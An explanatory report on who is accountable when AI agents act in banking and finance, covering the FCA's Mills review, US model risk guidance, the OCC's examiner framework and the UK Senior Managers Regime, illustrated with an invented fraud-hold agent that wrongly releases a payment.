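# Who is accountable when AI agents make decisions: financial supervision, law and organisational practice

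## What changes when an AI system acts instead of advising

An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model, pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as payment systems or databases. If a firm asked one to clear a backlog of complaints, the agent would work out the steps, look up the records, write to the customers and, if its permissions allowed, issue refunds. Banks, insurers and investment firms now use AI agents, mostly in modest roles. Supervisors, lawyers and the firms disagree about who should be accountable when an agent's decision harms someone.

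Assistive AI informs, drafts or recommends while a person takes each decision. Examples include a chatbot that explains mortgage terms and a program that recommends refusing a loan, if a loan officer then decides for herself. Signicat, a company that sells digital identity checks, drew the same distinction when it surveyed 4,050 consumers in nine European markets in August 2026. Biometric Update's *Banks prepare for AI agents, but consumers hesitate to hand over control* summarised assistance as meaning that the person "still makes the decision and presses submit". The distinction seems to matter to the public, since about 65% were happy for AI to give product information, help with forms or recommend products, while 6% would let it open a savings account from start to finish.

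Delegation means giving an AI agent authority to decide and act within set limits, without approval of each act. The person or firm on whose behalf the AI agent acts is its principal. A firm that puts an AI system to use in its own business is a deployer, and the company that builds the model or the AI agent is a developer. (A legal agent is something else: a person whom the law treats as acting for another and able to bind them.)

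Accountability is the duty to explain a decision, put it right and face consequences for it. Liability is a narrower, legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. A bank can meet its liability by refunding a customer even if nobody inside it can explain what went wrong. A manager who owes the customer nothing may still have to account to her employer or a regulator for the failure.

### A payment on hold

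Suppose a retail bank holds every payment that its fraud screening flags. Analysts used to review each case and decide whether to release the payment, but the bank now gives that job to an AI agent. An outside developer supplies the model, and the bank's engineers have connected it to the customer's payment history, the bank's messaging system, and a third-party service that scores the risk of the receiving account. The agent may release payments of up to £10,000 by itself, but an analyst must approve larger ones. Each morning, the analysts check a sample of the previous day's releases.

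Banks automated fraud checks long before AI agents existed. An older system might hold any first payment above £5,000 to a new payee until the customer confirms it by phone. Somebody wrote that rule in advance, anyone can read it, and the same facts always produce the same result. With a machine-learning model, no person writes out how the fraud score weighs its inputs, but the model still only takes in a payment and returns a number.

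The Board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, asked Sheldon Mills to review how AI would affect retail finance. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, Mills (2026) describes the older systems as built for well-defined tasks and predictable once in use. He says genuine AI agents decide for themselves how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a person. In the fraud case, no one has written down whether the AI agent should look at last year's payments before messaging the customer, or how much reassurance is enough, so it decides both afresh for each payment.

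AI agents are hard to count because people use the label more loosely than the definition allows. Mills warns that vendors and firms apply "agentic" to old rules-based workflows with little autonomy. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, also wrote in its *Response to call for views* (2025) that "agentic AI" had no consistent definition.

### Five roles for the person

Mills sorts uses of AI into five levels by the role left to the human. His scale draws on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues. The middle column below gives Mills's examples, and the last column applies each role to the held payment.

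| The person's role | Example from Mills | The held payment |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | AI summarises product terms | An analyst asks for a summary of the case, then decides |
| Collaborator | AI compares savings products while the user refines the search | Analyst and AI work through the evidence together; the analyst decides |
| Consultant | AI builds a plan for switching products and asks for preferences | AI works the case up to a proposed answer and asks the analyst about doubtful points |
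| Approver | AI prepares an application or transfer for approval | AI readies the release; the analyst approves or refuses it |
| Observer | AI executes approved actions and logs them for review | AI releases the payment or keeps the hold; the analyst checks afterwards |

The bank's AI agent belongs in two rows, because the analyst is an approver above £10,000 and an observer below it.

When an AI system acts instead of advising, its judgement replaces the person's at the last step. An approver can still refuse a specific payment, but an observer learns about it only after the money has gone, and only if the case comes up in her sample. The AI takes over some of the judgement earlier than that, though Mills is not quite consistent about where. In his executive summary, the AI in the consultant role compares options and recommends "while the human decides". In his chart of the same role, the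 AI leads and the human gives guidance, and in a later passage the system carries out tasks and asks for guidance when it needs it. On the second reading, the analyst still makes the decision, but the AI has already framed it by choosing which records to open and which doubts to raise. It would take evidence on how approvers behave at work to show whether one who clicks through two hundred prepared releases in a shift is exercising judgement.

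The risks change along the scale too. Mills associates the early roles with worries about accuracy and over-reliance, and the observer role with consent, audit, accountability and redress. He expects few parts of financial services to become entirely autonomous, and doubts that full autonomy would suit either the current rules or British public opinion, but he sees technical pressure in that direction. He cites tests by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which the length of software task that leading models could finish unaided rose from minutes to about 12 hours in the two years to February 2026. METR measures length by how long the task takes a person, and the models succeed at tasks of that length about half the time, far less often than a bank would want from anything that moves money.

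Two years earlier, Michael Hsu, then Acting Comptroller of the Currency and head of the US agency that supervises national banks, described a shorter version of the scale in a speech on financial stability, *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability* (Hsu, 2024). He used electronic trading as his precedent. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024), he said that trading technology first produced inputs for human decisions, then worked as a "co-pilot" that enhanced what people did, and finally acted as an "agent" executing its own decisions on their behalf. He expected AI in banks to follow the same path, and argued that the harm from weak controls would "increase steeply" with each stage. He advised banks to treat the stages as gates, and to have controls in place and know who is accountable before opening the next one.

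Hsu's sequence describes how an industry adopts a technology over years. Mills's roles can coexist in one firm, or in one fraud queue, so they are more useful for working out who decided what.

### From single decisions to limits

Banks already delegate when they employ people such as fraud analysts. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), Jonathan Hall, an outgoing external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in a November 2026 speech that AI agents might bring a "new age of delegation", but that neither delegation nor the risk of a delegate diverging from its principal's interests was new.

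When analysts reviewed held payments, the bank made a fresh decision on each one. With the AI agent, people make a few decisions in advance that apply to every case: the £10,000 limit, the tools, the wording of the instructions, and the circumstances in which the agent must stop and ask. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 holds a day and wrongly releases one in 500. Four bad payments then leave the bank each day without anyone having chosen to release them, although somebody did choose to accept an error rate of about that size, perhaps without ever putting it in those terms. Judging whether the decision was a good one now means judging the limit, and some people will be harmed even if the limit is sensible.

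Some actions are also much harder to undo than others. Mills notes that an AI agent might prepare an application, update a customer record or initiate a payment, and that some such actions are low-risk and reversible while others affect what a customer gets. He expects retail finance to settle on tiers of risk, with more automation for routine tasks that are easy to reverse and stronger controls for actions that are high in value or material to the customer. In the fraud queue, one AI agent's actions can fall into different tiers. If it wrongly keeps a hold, the customer is annoyed, but an analyst can release the money an hour later. A fraudster may empty the receiving account within minutes if the agent wrongly releases a hold. The bank could reasonably let the agent keep holds freely and restrict only its releases, though keeping a hold isn't entirely safe either, since a delayed payment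 can cause someone to lose a house purchase.

More parties can also be involved when an AI system acts. An assistive tool usually gives one answer to one person, who can weigh it. An AI agent may use a model from one company, a risk score from another and a database run by a third before it acts. Mills describes a growing use of specialised AI agents that divide a task, coordinate and check one another's work. One agent's error can become the next agent's input without a person seeing it.

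### One wrong release, traced backwards

A customer of the invented bank sends £8,000 to the seller of a van she found online, but the van does not exist. The bank's screening flags the payment because the payee is new. The AI agent finds payments of similar size in her history and gets a low risk score for the receiving account. It then messages her to ask whether she made the payment herself. She truthfully says yes, and the agent releases the money. By the afternoon, the fraudster has moved it out of the account.

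The fraudster caused the loss and has gone. The customer authorised and confirmed the payment, but the AI agent asked her the wrong question. If it had asked whether she had seen the van, she might have stopped. It was following instructions that the bank's product team wrote after a run of complaints about needless holds, which included a line about keeping friction low. The low risk score came from a supplier that refreshes its data weekly, and the fraudster opened the account four days ago. The bank's testers had checked the agent thoroughly, but on an earlier version of the model. The developer has since released a version that gives more weight to a customer's confirmation. The head of fraud operations based the £10,000 limit on those tests. The analyst on duty the next morning checked a sample of payments that did not include this one. UK rules make a senior manager personally accountable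 for the area, and no firm asked Mills to change that.

All of these people contributed to the loss, and almost all could show that their own part worked as intended. Under the old process, the search for someone accountable would have ended with the analyst who read the file and approved the release. She might have been blameless, since fraudsters often fool careful people, but she could have told the bank why she approved it. The AI agent's log can show what the agent looked up and when, but it may not show why the agent treated that information as sufficient. Mills points out that firms cannot always show how a model reached a result, and that models may answer similar questions differently. Rerunning the case might therefore not reproduce the release. In an article adapted from his 2024 speech, Hsu attributed the difficulty to AI's ability to "learn", which makes it powerful but also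 brings "greatly diffused accountability".

This does not mean that no one is responsible. The bank's name is on the account, and there are strong arguments for holding the bank responsible and looking no further. But in the old case there was an obvious first person to ask, whereas here there are several plausible answers to who is responsible. Those answers point to different remedies: asking the customer a better question, using fresher data, running new tests after each model update, or setting a lower limit.

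### How far UK firms have gone

The fullest count of AI agents in UK finance comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the FCA. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about AI agents, and 80% of those 105 had deployed some, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). A further 14% planned to within a year.

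Most of these AI agents support decisions that people make and execute. In DIGIT's breakdown, where one firm can appear in several categories, 80% of firms reported AI agents for decision support, 46% had systems that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Another 2%, or about two of the 105 firms, had agents with broad autonomy, able to start and finish actions with little human involvement at the time.

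That last figure has received the most attention, but it probably understates delegation. Nearly half the respondents had an AI agent that executes within predefined rules, and such an agent also acts without anyone approving each action. It is harder to tell how much these agents decide for themselves, and some may be close to the old fraud rule under a newer name.

The tasks given to AI agents are modest so far, with office productivity and coding the most common uses. About 16% of respondents used agents for automated messages to customers, or 34% counting planned deployments. No more than 9% used or planned to use them to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. The invented bank, whose AI agent releases payments, is ahead of nearly all of the respondents. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) shows a similar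 pattern for AI of all kinds worldwide, with four of the five leading uses in the back office.

The survey was voluntary, as the law firm Burges Salmon noted, and firms that are active in AI may well have been more likely to reply. Legal 500 cautions that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. It adds that both the respondents and the scope of the questions have changed since 2024, which weakens the evidence for a rise in AI use from 75% of firms to 86%. A few large firms also dominate the totals. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the top ten respondents accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of those that firms rated highly material.

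Other counts differ widely. CIO Dive relates that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy. This can be consistent with the regulators' 2%, because "autonomy" can cover much less than "broad autonomy". Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates in July and August 2026 and found 30% using AI agents and 25% piloting them, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！*. The regulators' 2% matches the share in the Bank's 2024 survey, in which, The Stack reported, one in 50 uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions. The match does not show that nothing has changed, because the 2024 survey counted uses and the new one counts firms.

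DIGIT reports that 94% of full-survey respondents had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems, and monitoring is an observer's entire job. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for the AI they had built themselves, against 24% for systems they had bought in. For bought-in systems, most relied instead on the supplier's assurances and the contract. In the held-payment example, this would leave the invented bank depending on its developer to explain why an updated model had started treating customers as more trustworthy.

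## Why US bank guidance on models left AI agents out, and what changed in 2026

US supervisors have advised banks since 2011 on how to check the models they rely on, including models from outside suppliers. Bankers call this work model risk management, and it includes testing, approving, monitoring and documenting quantitative models. In April 2026 the supervisors rewrote the advice and left out AI agents. In November one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued a separate document that covers AI agents, but it is written for OCC examiners and places no new duties on banks.

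The 2011 guidance came from the OCC, which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve, which supervises bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks. It is usually called SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many other state-chartered banks, adopted it in 2017. Related documents followed, including a booklet for examiners and a 2021 statement on models that help detect money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that withdrew this material, says the agency told community banks in 2025 that the guidance did not require them to validate models every year, as some had presumably thought.

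On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13.

### What model risk management asks of a bank

The bank in the van case has at least one conventional model, the fraud screening that determines which payments to hold. Suppose the bank is American and the model estimates the probability that each payment is fraudulent. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the bank would first state clearly what the model is for. It would list the model in an inventory, with enough information to understand its risks, both alone and in combination with other models. The developers would test it, for instance on payments set aside during development or on payments from a later period.

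Validation normally comes before a model's first use. Validators examine the design, the assumptions and the choice of data, and work out where the model becomes unreliable. If a bank urgently needs the model before validation is finished, the agencies suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely until then.

Once the model is running, the bank compares its outputs with what happened, which the agencies call outcomes analysis. If the model gave 10,000 payments a 2% chance of fraud, about 200 should be fraudulent. If 350 are, the bank may need to recalibrate the model or build a new one. The bank also keeps monitoring the model, because products, customers and fraudsters change.

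The agencies emphasise "effective challenge", which means that the people who criticise a model should know enough to find its faults, be independent enough to stay objective, and have the standing to get it changed. The agencies also call it sound practice to decide which individuals are responsible for development, validation and monitoring. So model risk management partly settles who is accountable, at least for models.

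Buying a model from a supplier complicates this work because the bank may never see the model's code or the data behind it. The agencies still think the bank should validate the model, by itself or through an outside party, and keep checking that it is accurate and fit for its purpose. How much effort this warrants depends on how heavily the business relies on the model's output and what the output is for. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

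### Is the AI agent a model?

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method, system or approach that applies theories from statistics, economics or finance and turns input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules with no such theory behind them. The fraud screening easily meets this definition. The older rule that held any large first payment does not, because it is deterministic.

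The AI agent that decides whether to release held payments is harder to classify. It probably meets the first element, because the language model inside it is complex and works by calculation, and "system" is broad enough to include the tools and instructions around it. The second element fits only part of the agent. The developer trained the language model by statistical methods, but whether a payment is released also depends on the product team's plain-English instruction to keep friction low and on a fixed limit above which an analyst must approve the release.

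The third element is the obstacle, because the AI agent sends a message, releases a payment or keeps the hold, and none of these is an estimate. Releasing a payment arguably amounts to estimating that fraud is unlikely, and a conventional lending model can also end in a yes or a no. That argument works for the release, but it doesn't cover the question that the AI agent put to the customer.

In the third footnote of the guidance, the agencies explicitly exclude generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) and agentic AI from its scope, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models. The agencies would hardly have needed the footnote if they had thought the definition already excluded all generative and agentic systems.

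For the invented bank, the guidance rather oddly covers the screening that flagged the payment, and most likely the supplier's risk score for the receiving account, but not the AI agent that received both results and released the payment.

### Where the usual checks stop working

The only reasons the agencies give for excluding AI agents are that the technology is new and changing rapidly. Applying the same checks to the AI agent as to the fraud screening shows more specific problems.

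Outcomes analysis works well when a model produces a number that a bank can check against later events. The bank could count how many of the AI agent's releases turned out to be fraudulent, but that count would not distinguish the van payment from a release where the AI agent asked a sensible question and the customer lied. It would also include as a success any payment that happened to be genuine, even if the AI agent had skipped every check. To judge an action, the bank has to know whether the AI agent had permission to take it and how the AI agent decided to take it, as well as the outcome.

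Validation relies on the system staying roughly the same afterwards. An AI agent's behaviour depends on its underlying model, its written instructions and the tools engineers connect to it. A product team could change how the agent treats customers by adding one sentence to its instructions, without changing anything a validator would recognise as the model.

The supplier can also alter the model after the bank has finished testing, as happened in the van case. The April guidance covers suppliers, and the agencies list the frequency and scope of model changes among the factors that should affect how often a bank validates. But a bank can only respond to changes it knows about, and the developer of a general-purpose AI model may update it for thousands of clients at once, with no particular bank in mind.

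Finally, errors can build up across steps. If an AI agent takes ten steps on a case and gets each one right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 18% of its cases will contain at least one wrong step. Real errors aren't independent, because the agent may notice a mistake and correct it, or one misread record may spoil everything that follows. The bank therefore can't learn how often whole cases go wrong by testing each step separately. The agencies want banks to consider the combined risk of models that share data or depend on one another, but that advice fits a bank whose credit model feeds its capital model better than one AI agent working on a single case.

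Much of model risk management still applies to AI agents. A bank can list its agents in an inventory, give independent experts the power to challenge them, and monitor them in use. The problems are mostly with validation and outcomes analysis, which produce the evidence that a model works.

### What the exclusion left in place

In the third footnote, the agencies also say that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide the controls on any tool, process or system that the guidance leaves out. A bank with an AI agent therefore still has to work out suitable controls, but without the agencies' description of what good ones look like.

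Even if the guidance had covered AI agents, it would not have given the bank binding rules. The agencies state that the guidance contains no enforceable standards, and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Another footnote says supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices", US banking law's general test for imprudent conduct that puts a bank at abnormal risk.

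An examiner who finds that a bank keeps no inventory of its models can't criticise the bank merely for departing from the guidance. But if the missing inventory means that nobody has tested a model on which a large part of the loan book depends, she may be able to treat that as an unsafe practice and act on it. The test for unsafe practices covers all of a bank's business, including its AI agents, so excluding agents from the guidance removed advice about them without changing the law.

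An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complained that the agencies had left bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, particularly AI agents. The agencies seem to have expected this complaint. In its April bulletin, the OCC wrote that they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management generally, and on banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular.

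### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published its own document, Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduces a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use "super intelligence", or SI. An executive order of autumn 2026 made this the federal government's new term for what US law had called artificial intelligence, and it covers ordinary chatbots as well as more advanced systems.

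The OCC (2026) says in the framework that the April principles apply only to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so the new document is "more applicable to generative and agentic SI". It also says it used AI to help prepare the framework, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

The OCC's main principle is that a bank's controls could become more intensive as the potential consequences of failure or misuse grow. It suggests classifying risk by those consequences, how much agency the bank has transferred to the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. This departs from the April guidance, which excludes simple deterministic rules from the definition of a model because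 of how they work, regardless of what they can do.

The OCC sorts its material under six pillars:

- **Purpose:** what the system may do.
- **Risk:** what follows if its output or action is not fit for purpose.
- **Control:** what might prevent unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions.
- **Oversight:** who monitors the system and who is accountable for its use.
- **Resilience:** how the bank detects, contains and repairs failures while critical business continues.
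- **Assurance:** what evidence shows that the controls still work.

The sixteen components under these pillars are permitted use, risk classification, human oversight, governance and accountability, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, suppliers, operational resilience, cybersecurity, performance monitoring, testing, documentation, internal audit, and reporting. Most of these would be familiar to any bank risk manager, but the OCC also discusses how AI might affect each one. Some of that discussion addresses the difficulties with the April guidance quite directly.

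The OCC suggests that a bank write down, in testable terms, what the system may and may not do before deploying it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes the OCC's view that activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even when the result "appears reasonable". That covers the release that turned out fine although the AI agent skipped its checks. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC also recognises that validating a system once may not be enough when prompts, model updates or third parties can change what it does.

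The OCC also considers an AI agent that keeps running without technical faults while doing harm. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, it suggests safeguards such as rate limits, restricted permissions and ways to suspend the system, and asks whether suppliers must give advance notice of material changes to their models. With that notice, the invented bank would at least have known that its tests were out of date.

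The framework includes four illustrative risk tiers. The table condenses them from Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026).

| Tier | Profile | The OCC's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly, with full or partial autonomy; hard or impossible to reverse; high impact on customers or finances | Autonomous payments; real-time credit decisions; release of fraud holds |
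| 2: High | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision while a person monitors; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting; messages that an AI agent sends to customers; handling of money-laundering alerts |
| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; limited sensitive data; reversible | Document summaries for credit memos; research help |
| 4: Low | No customer or financial data; no direct action; full human control | Office productivity tools; general coding help |

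The top tier explicitly includes releasing fraud holds, which is the invented AI agent's only job. The larger payments that an analyst must approve are harder to classify. Mandatory approval and reversibility are both features of the third tier, but a released payment is very hard to recover. The OCC leaves such cases to judgement. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* notes that the framework prescribes neither a scoring formula nor a fixed set of controls for each tier.

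The OCC's terms for human oversight also show a weakness in the invented bank's arrangements. Crowell & Moring explain that "human-in-the-loop" generally means a person reviews and approves an action before it happens, while "human-on-the-loop" means a person actively monitors and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The bank's analysts do neither, because they sample each day's releases the next morning, too late to stop them.

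### What the OCC says about accountability

The OCC's framework places accountability under its oversight pillar. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC suggests that a bank's board and senior management may identify accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI, assign responsibilities, and receive information about important uses. The bank may support this with a complete inventory and a person who has authority to approve or refuse a system at significant points in its life. Internal reports may name the accountable owners and record incidents, exceptions to controls, and compensation or corrections for customers.

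With such an arrangement in the van case, the bank could have looked up the AI agent's owner in the inventory and asked that person first. If the bank had also required approval for changes to the agent's instructions, someone would have had to sign off the line about friction and could have explained why they did. The customer might still have lost her money, but the bank could have found the cause much sooner.

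However, the OCC says only that a bank "may" do these things. It leaves the bank to choose the accountable executive and does not specify what should happen to that person after a failure. It offers much more on how to explain a decision and correct it. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC's suggestions include identifying every customer affected by an error and independently checking that the remedy is complete.

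### Who is still outside

The framework also has a limited audience. Steptoe notes that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess their own AI, and that the OCC says it creates no new supervisory expectation or enforceable standard. Law firms have still advised banks to study it. That advice is reasonable, because the framework shows what an examiner may ask, and a bank that ignores it may have a harder examination.

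Only OCC examiners have the framework, though. If a national bank and a state-chartered bank buy the same AI agent, an OCC examiner can consult the framework at the national bank, but a Federal Reserve or FDIC examiner at the state-chartered bank had no published federal equivalent as of late November 2026. State examiners do have one, because the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents the state regulators, released its own AI framework in September.

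The agencies do not appear to have issued the joint request for information, which would be the obvious route to a common federal position. Steptoe's mid-November account of the background covers the April guidance, the state supervisors' framework and the OCC's, but does not mention a joint request. The FDIC has published a different request, about how it examines banks' information technology. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the FDIC refers to agentic AI in that request and asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from properly controlled experiments. The answers could be useful, but the request starts from cybersecurity and IT risk, and AI agents are only one of its subjects.

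The Federal Reserve has raised the question but not yet settled it. PYMNTS's *Fed Prepares New Playbook to Support Bank AI Adoption* quotes Michelle Bowman, its Vice Chair for Supervision, as saying that "it is necessary to determine whether our framework is appropriate". She also promised to keep considering supervisory approaches as new AI tools came out. For now, the April guidance, which leaves out AI agents, remains the Federal Reserve's main written position on models.

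Examiners have been asking questions even without a document. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations. By October the questions had become more pointed. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) says two unnamed people told Reuters that all three agencies were asking what limits banks placed on AI systems, whether banks could audit the decisions of AI agents, and how they would shut down an autonomous system. The agencies declined to comment. If the report is right, examiners were already asking about much of what the OCC's framework covers three weeks before it was published.

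### Was there ever a gap?

That history supports those who say the gap was small. In the opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) accepted that rapid progress might make definitive guidance impractical, but argued that banks still had to face the risks. Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had tools they could use.

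According to Legal 500, the OCC states in the framework that AI "does not change the bank's underlying legal obligations". If an AI agent tells a customer the wrong fee, the bank may have broken the same consumer protection law as if an employee had said it. If an AI agent wrongly closes a money-laundering alert, the bank may have breached the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law on the subject. Both laws apply whether or not the agencies class an AI agent as a model. American Banker cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The starting number must have been tiny, and the figure is not specific to banks, but it suggests that claimants have found existing law usable.

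This reply is convincing about liability but weaker on how a bank should prevent the harm. Consumer law forbids a bank to mislead a customer about a fee, but it does not specify how often the bank should retest an AI agent or who should approve a new line in the agent's instructions. General risk management covers those questions, but each bank has to find its own answers, and examiners have no agreed standard for judging them. The OCC evidently saw some need for such a standard, since it wrote sixteen components on the subject.

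A standard is also less useful if examiners can't act on what it shows. Examiners usually act formally by issuing a "matter requiring attention", a written finding that a bank must address. Crowell & Moring explain that the OCC and the FDIC tightened the criteria for these findings from 2 November 2026, two days before the framework appeared. A finding now requires an actual breach of banking or related law, or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for material financial risk. The chance of a future breach is not enough by itself, although the financial-risk criteria can justify a finding before any loss occurs. The Federal Reserve has dealt with its own findings separately.

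The agencies have been moving in the same direction elsewhere. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* describes a proposal to replace the agencies' 2023 guidance on suppliers, partly because banks had read it as prescriptive and applied heavy oversight regardless of risk. But Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on regulators to scrap the higher bar for supervisory criticism, arguing that it could obstruct the oversight that AI-related risks require.

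Suppose an OCC examiner visits the invented bank and finds that the product team changed the AI agent's instructions without testing them. No customer has complained yet. Releasing fraud holds is a top-tier use under the framework, so she has good reason to think this is serious, and she can raise it with the bank's managers. To make a formal finding, she would have to show that the bank had already broken the law or had taken a material financial risk. If the AI agent wrongly releases four payments a day, each the size of the van payment, the losses come to just under £12 million a year. A large bank could absorb that, so the practice might never meet the financial criteria, even though some customers would lose their savings.

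## The view that firms and named managers already answer for their AI agents

British regulators hold that a firm must meet its obligations whatever tools it uses, and that a named person inside the firm must answer for each area of its business. On this view, if an AI agent releases the wrong payment, the firm and the person responsible for that area are already accountable, so AI agents need no new theory of accountability.

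The case for starting with the firm is strong. A bank accepts duties to its customers and regulators in return for permission to do business. If it could shed those duties by giving a task to software or a supplier, it would have a reason to automate whatever carried the most legal risk. According to Legal 500, the FCA and three other UK regulators issued a joint statement on 30 October 2026 about personal AI agents, which buy things or contact businesses for a user. They said that an AI agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation deploying it. The same day, the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, said that a business that buys a customer-facing AI agent from a supplier remains responsible for what the agent does.

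The bank is also best placed to act because it chose the task, the £10,000 limit and the supplier, and can change all three. The customer who paid for the van knows who her bank is but not who built the model, and she would have little chance of proving whether the model, the supplier's risk score or the product team's instruction caused her loss.

Firms may come to treat fines as a cost of doing business, and holding a named manager accountable as well addresses this weakness. Mills considers a race in which firms put growth through AI above all else and budget for the penalties. He thinks personal accountability could be an important check on this, because the people who run the business would themselves have something to lose.

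### How the Senior Managers Regime works

The UK's Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals in financial firms personally accountable for defined areas of business. It began with banks in March 2016 and later spread to most firms that the FCA regulates. Each firm divides responsibility for its business among its senior managers, applies for regulatory approval of each one, and sets out in a Statement of Responsibilities what that person is accountable for. The regime has no separate post for AI, so the senior manager responsible for an area of business also answers for the AI agents that work in it.

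Under the regime, banks answer to both the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises their safety and soundness. Either regulator can act against a senior manager in two main ways.

One route to accountability is the conduct rules, which are personal standards of behaviour. Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 requires a senior manager to take reasonable steps to ensure that her part of the business complies with regulatory requirements. The next rule, on delegation, requires her to delegate her responsibilities to "an appropriate person", and an AI agent is not one. This may not matter much, because Rule 2 is broad.

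The other route is the statutory duty of responsibility, in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. A regulator has to establish that:

- the firm breached a regulatory requirement;
- the senior manager was responsible at the time for managing the activity in which the breach occurred;
- she did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

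The regulator must prove all three. Parliament had at first passed a law that would have required senior managers in banks to prove that they took reasonable steps, but it dropped that requirement in 2016. The change matters for AI agents because a regulator that cannot work out what went wrong may also struggle to show what the manager should have done.

On both routes, the test is whether the manager took reasonable steps, and there is no fixed list of these. The regulators consider what a competent person in the same post would have done at the time, given what the manager knew or should have found out. They also look at the scale and complexity of the business, how she supervised whatever she delegated, and how she responded to warnings. If she took every reasonable step and the firm still broke a rule, the firm is accountable for the breach and she is not.

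A regulator that proves its case can fine the manager, censure her publicly, restrict her role or ban her from the industry. None of the fine goes to the customer, who has to seek compensation from the bank.

### One bad release, two managers

Suppose the FCA investigates the van payment. It would begin with the bank, because the duty of responsibility depends on a breach by the firm. Wrongly releasing one payment probably isn't a breach. Under the Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules that require firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, the FCA would look at how the bank ran the AI agent as a whole. Suppose it concludes that the bank breached the Duty by letting the agent release payments using a version of the model that nobody at the bank had tested. The senior manager responsible for fraud controls, to whom the head of fraud operations reports, would then have to account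 for her own part.

In one version of events, she has good records. A paper from before the launch sets out the £10,000 limit, the expected error rate of one release in 500, what that would cost customers, and why she accepted it. Nobody may change the agent's instructions without a test and a signature. The contract requires the developer to give 30 days' notice of any change to the model. She receives a weekly report comparing the agent's releases with later fraud claims. The developer then updates the model without giving notice. When the weekly report shows a jump in bad releases, she cuts the limit to £500 the same afternoon, two days after the van buyer lost her £8,000.

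To act against this manager, the FCA would have to identify something she should have done and didn't. It might argue that the bank should have run a fixed set of test cases every night, which would have caught an unannounced change by the next morning. Such tests are sensible, but the FCA would need to show that a competent manager in her position would have insisted on them, and she has a good defence.

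In the other version, she approved the AI agent after watching the supplier's demonstration. Nobody wrote down why the limit was £10,000. The product team did not tell her when it added its line about keeping friction low. Her monthly report shows how many holds the agent cleared and how quickly, but not how many of the releases were fraudulent. Two analysts had emailed her to say that checking a sample the next morning was too late to get any money back, and she did not reply.

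Here the FCA could list several easy steps she failed to take, and the unanswered email would probably count most against her. None of those steps required her to understand the model, so saying that she could not have understood it would not help her.

Missing records do not always hurt the manager, though, because the regulator has the burden of proof and sparse records contain less evidence of what she knew. She would be unwise to rely on that, since failing to record an important decision itself looks like a missed step.

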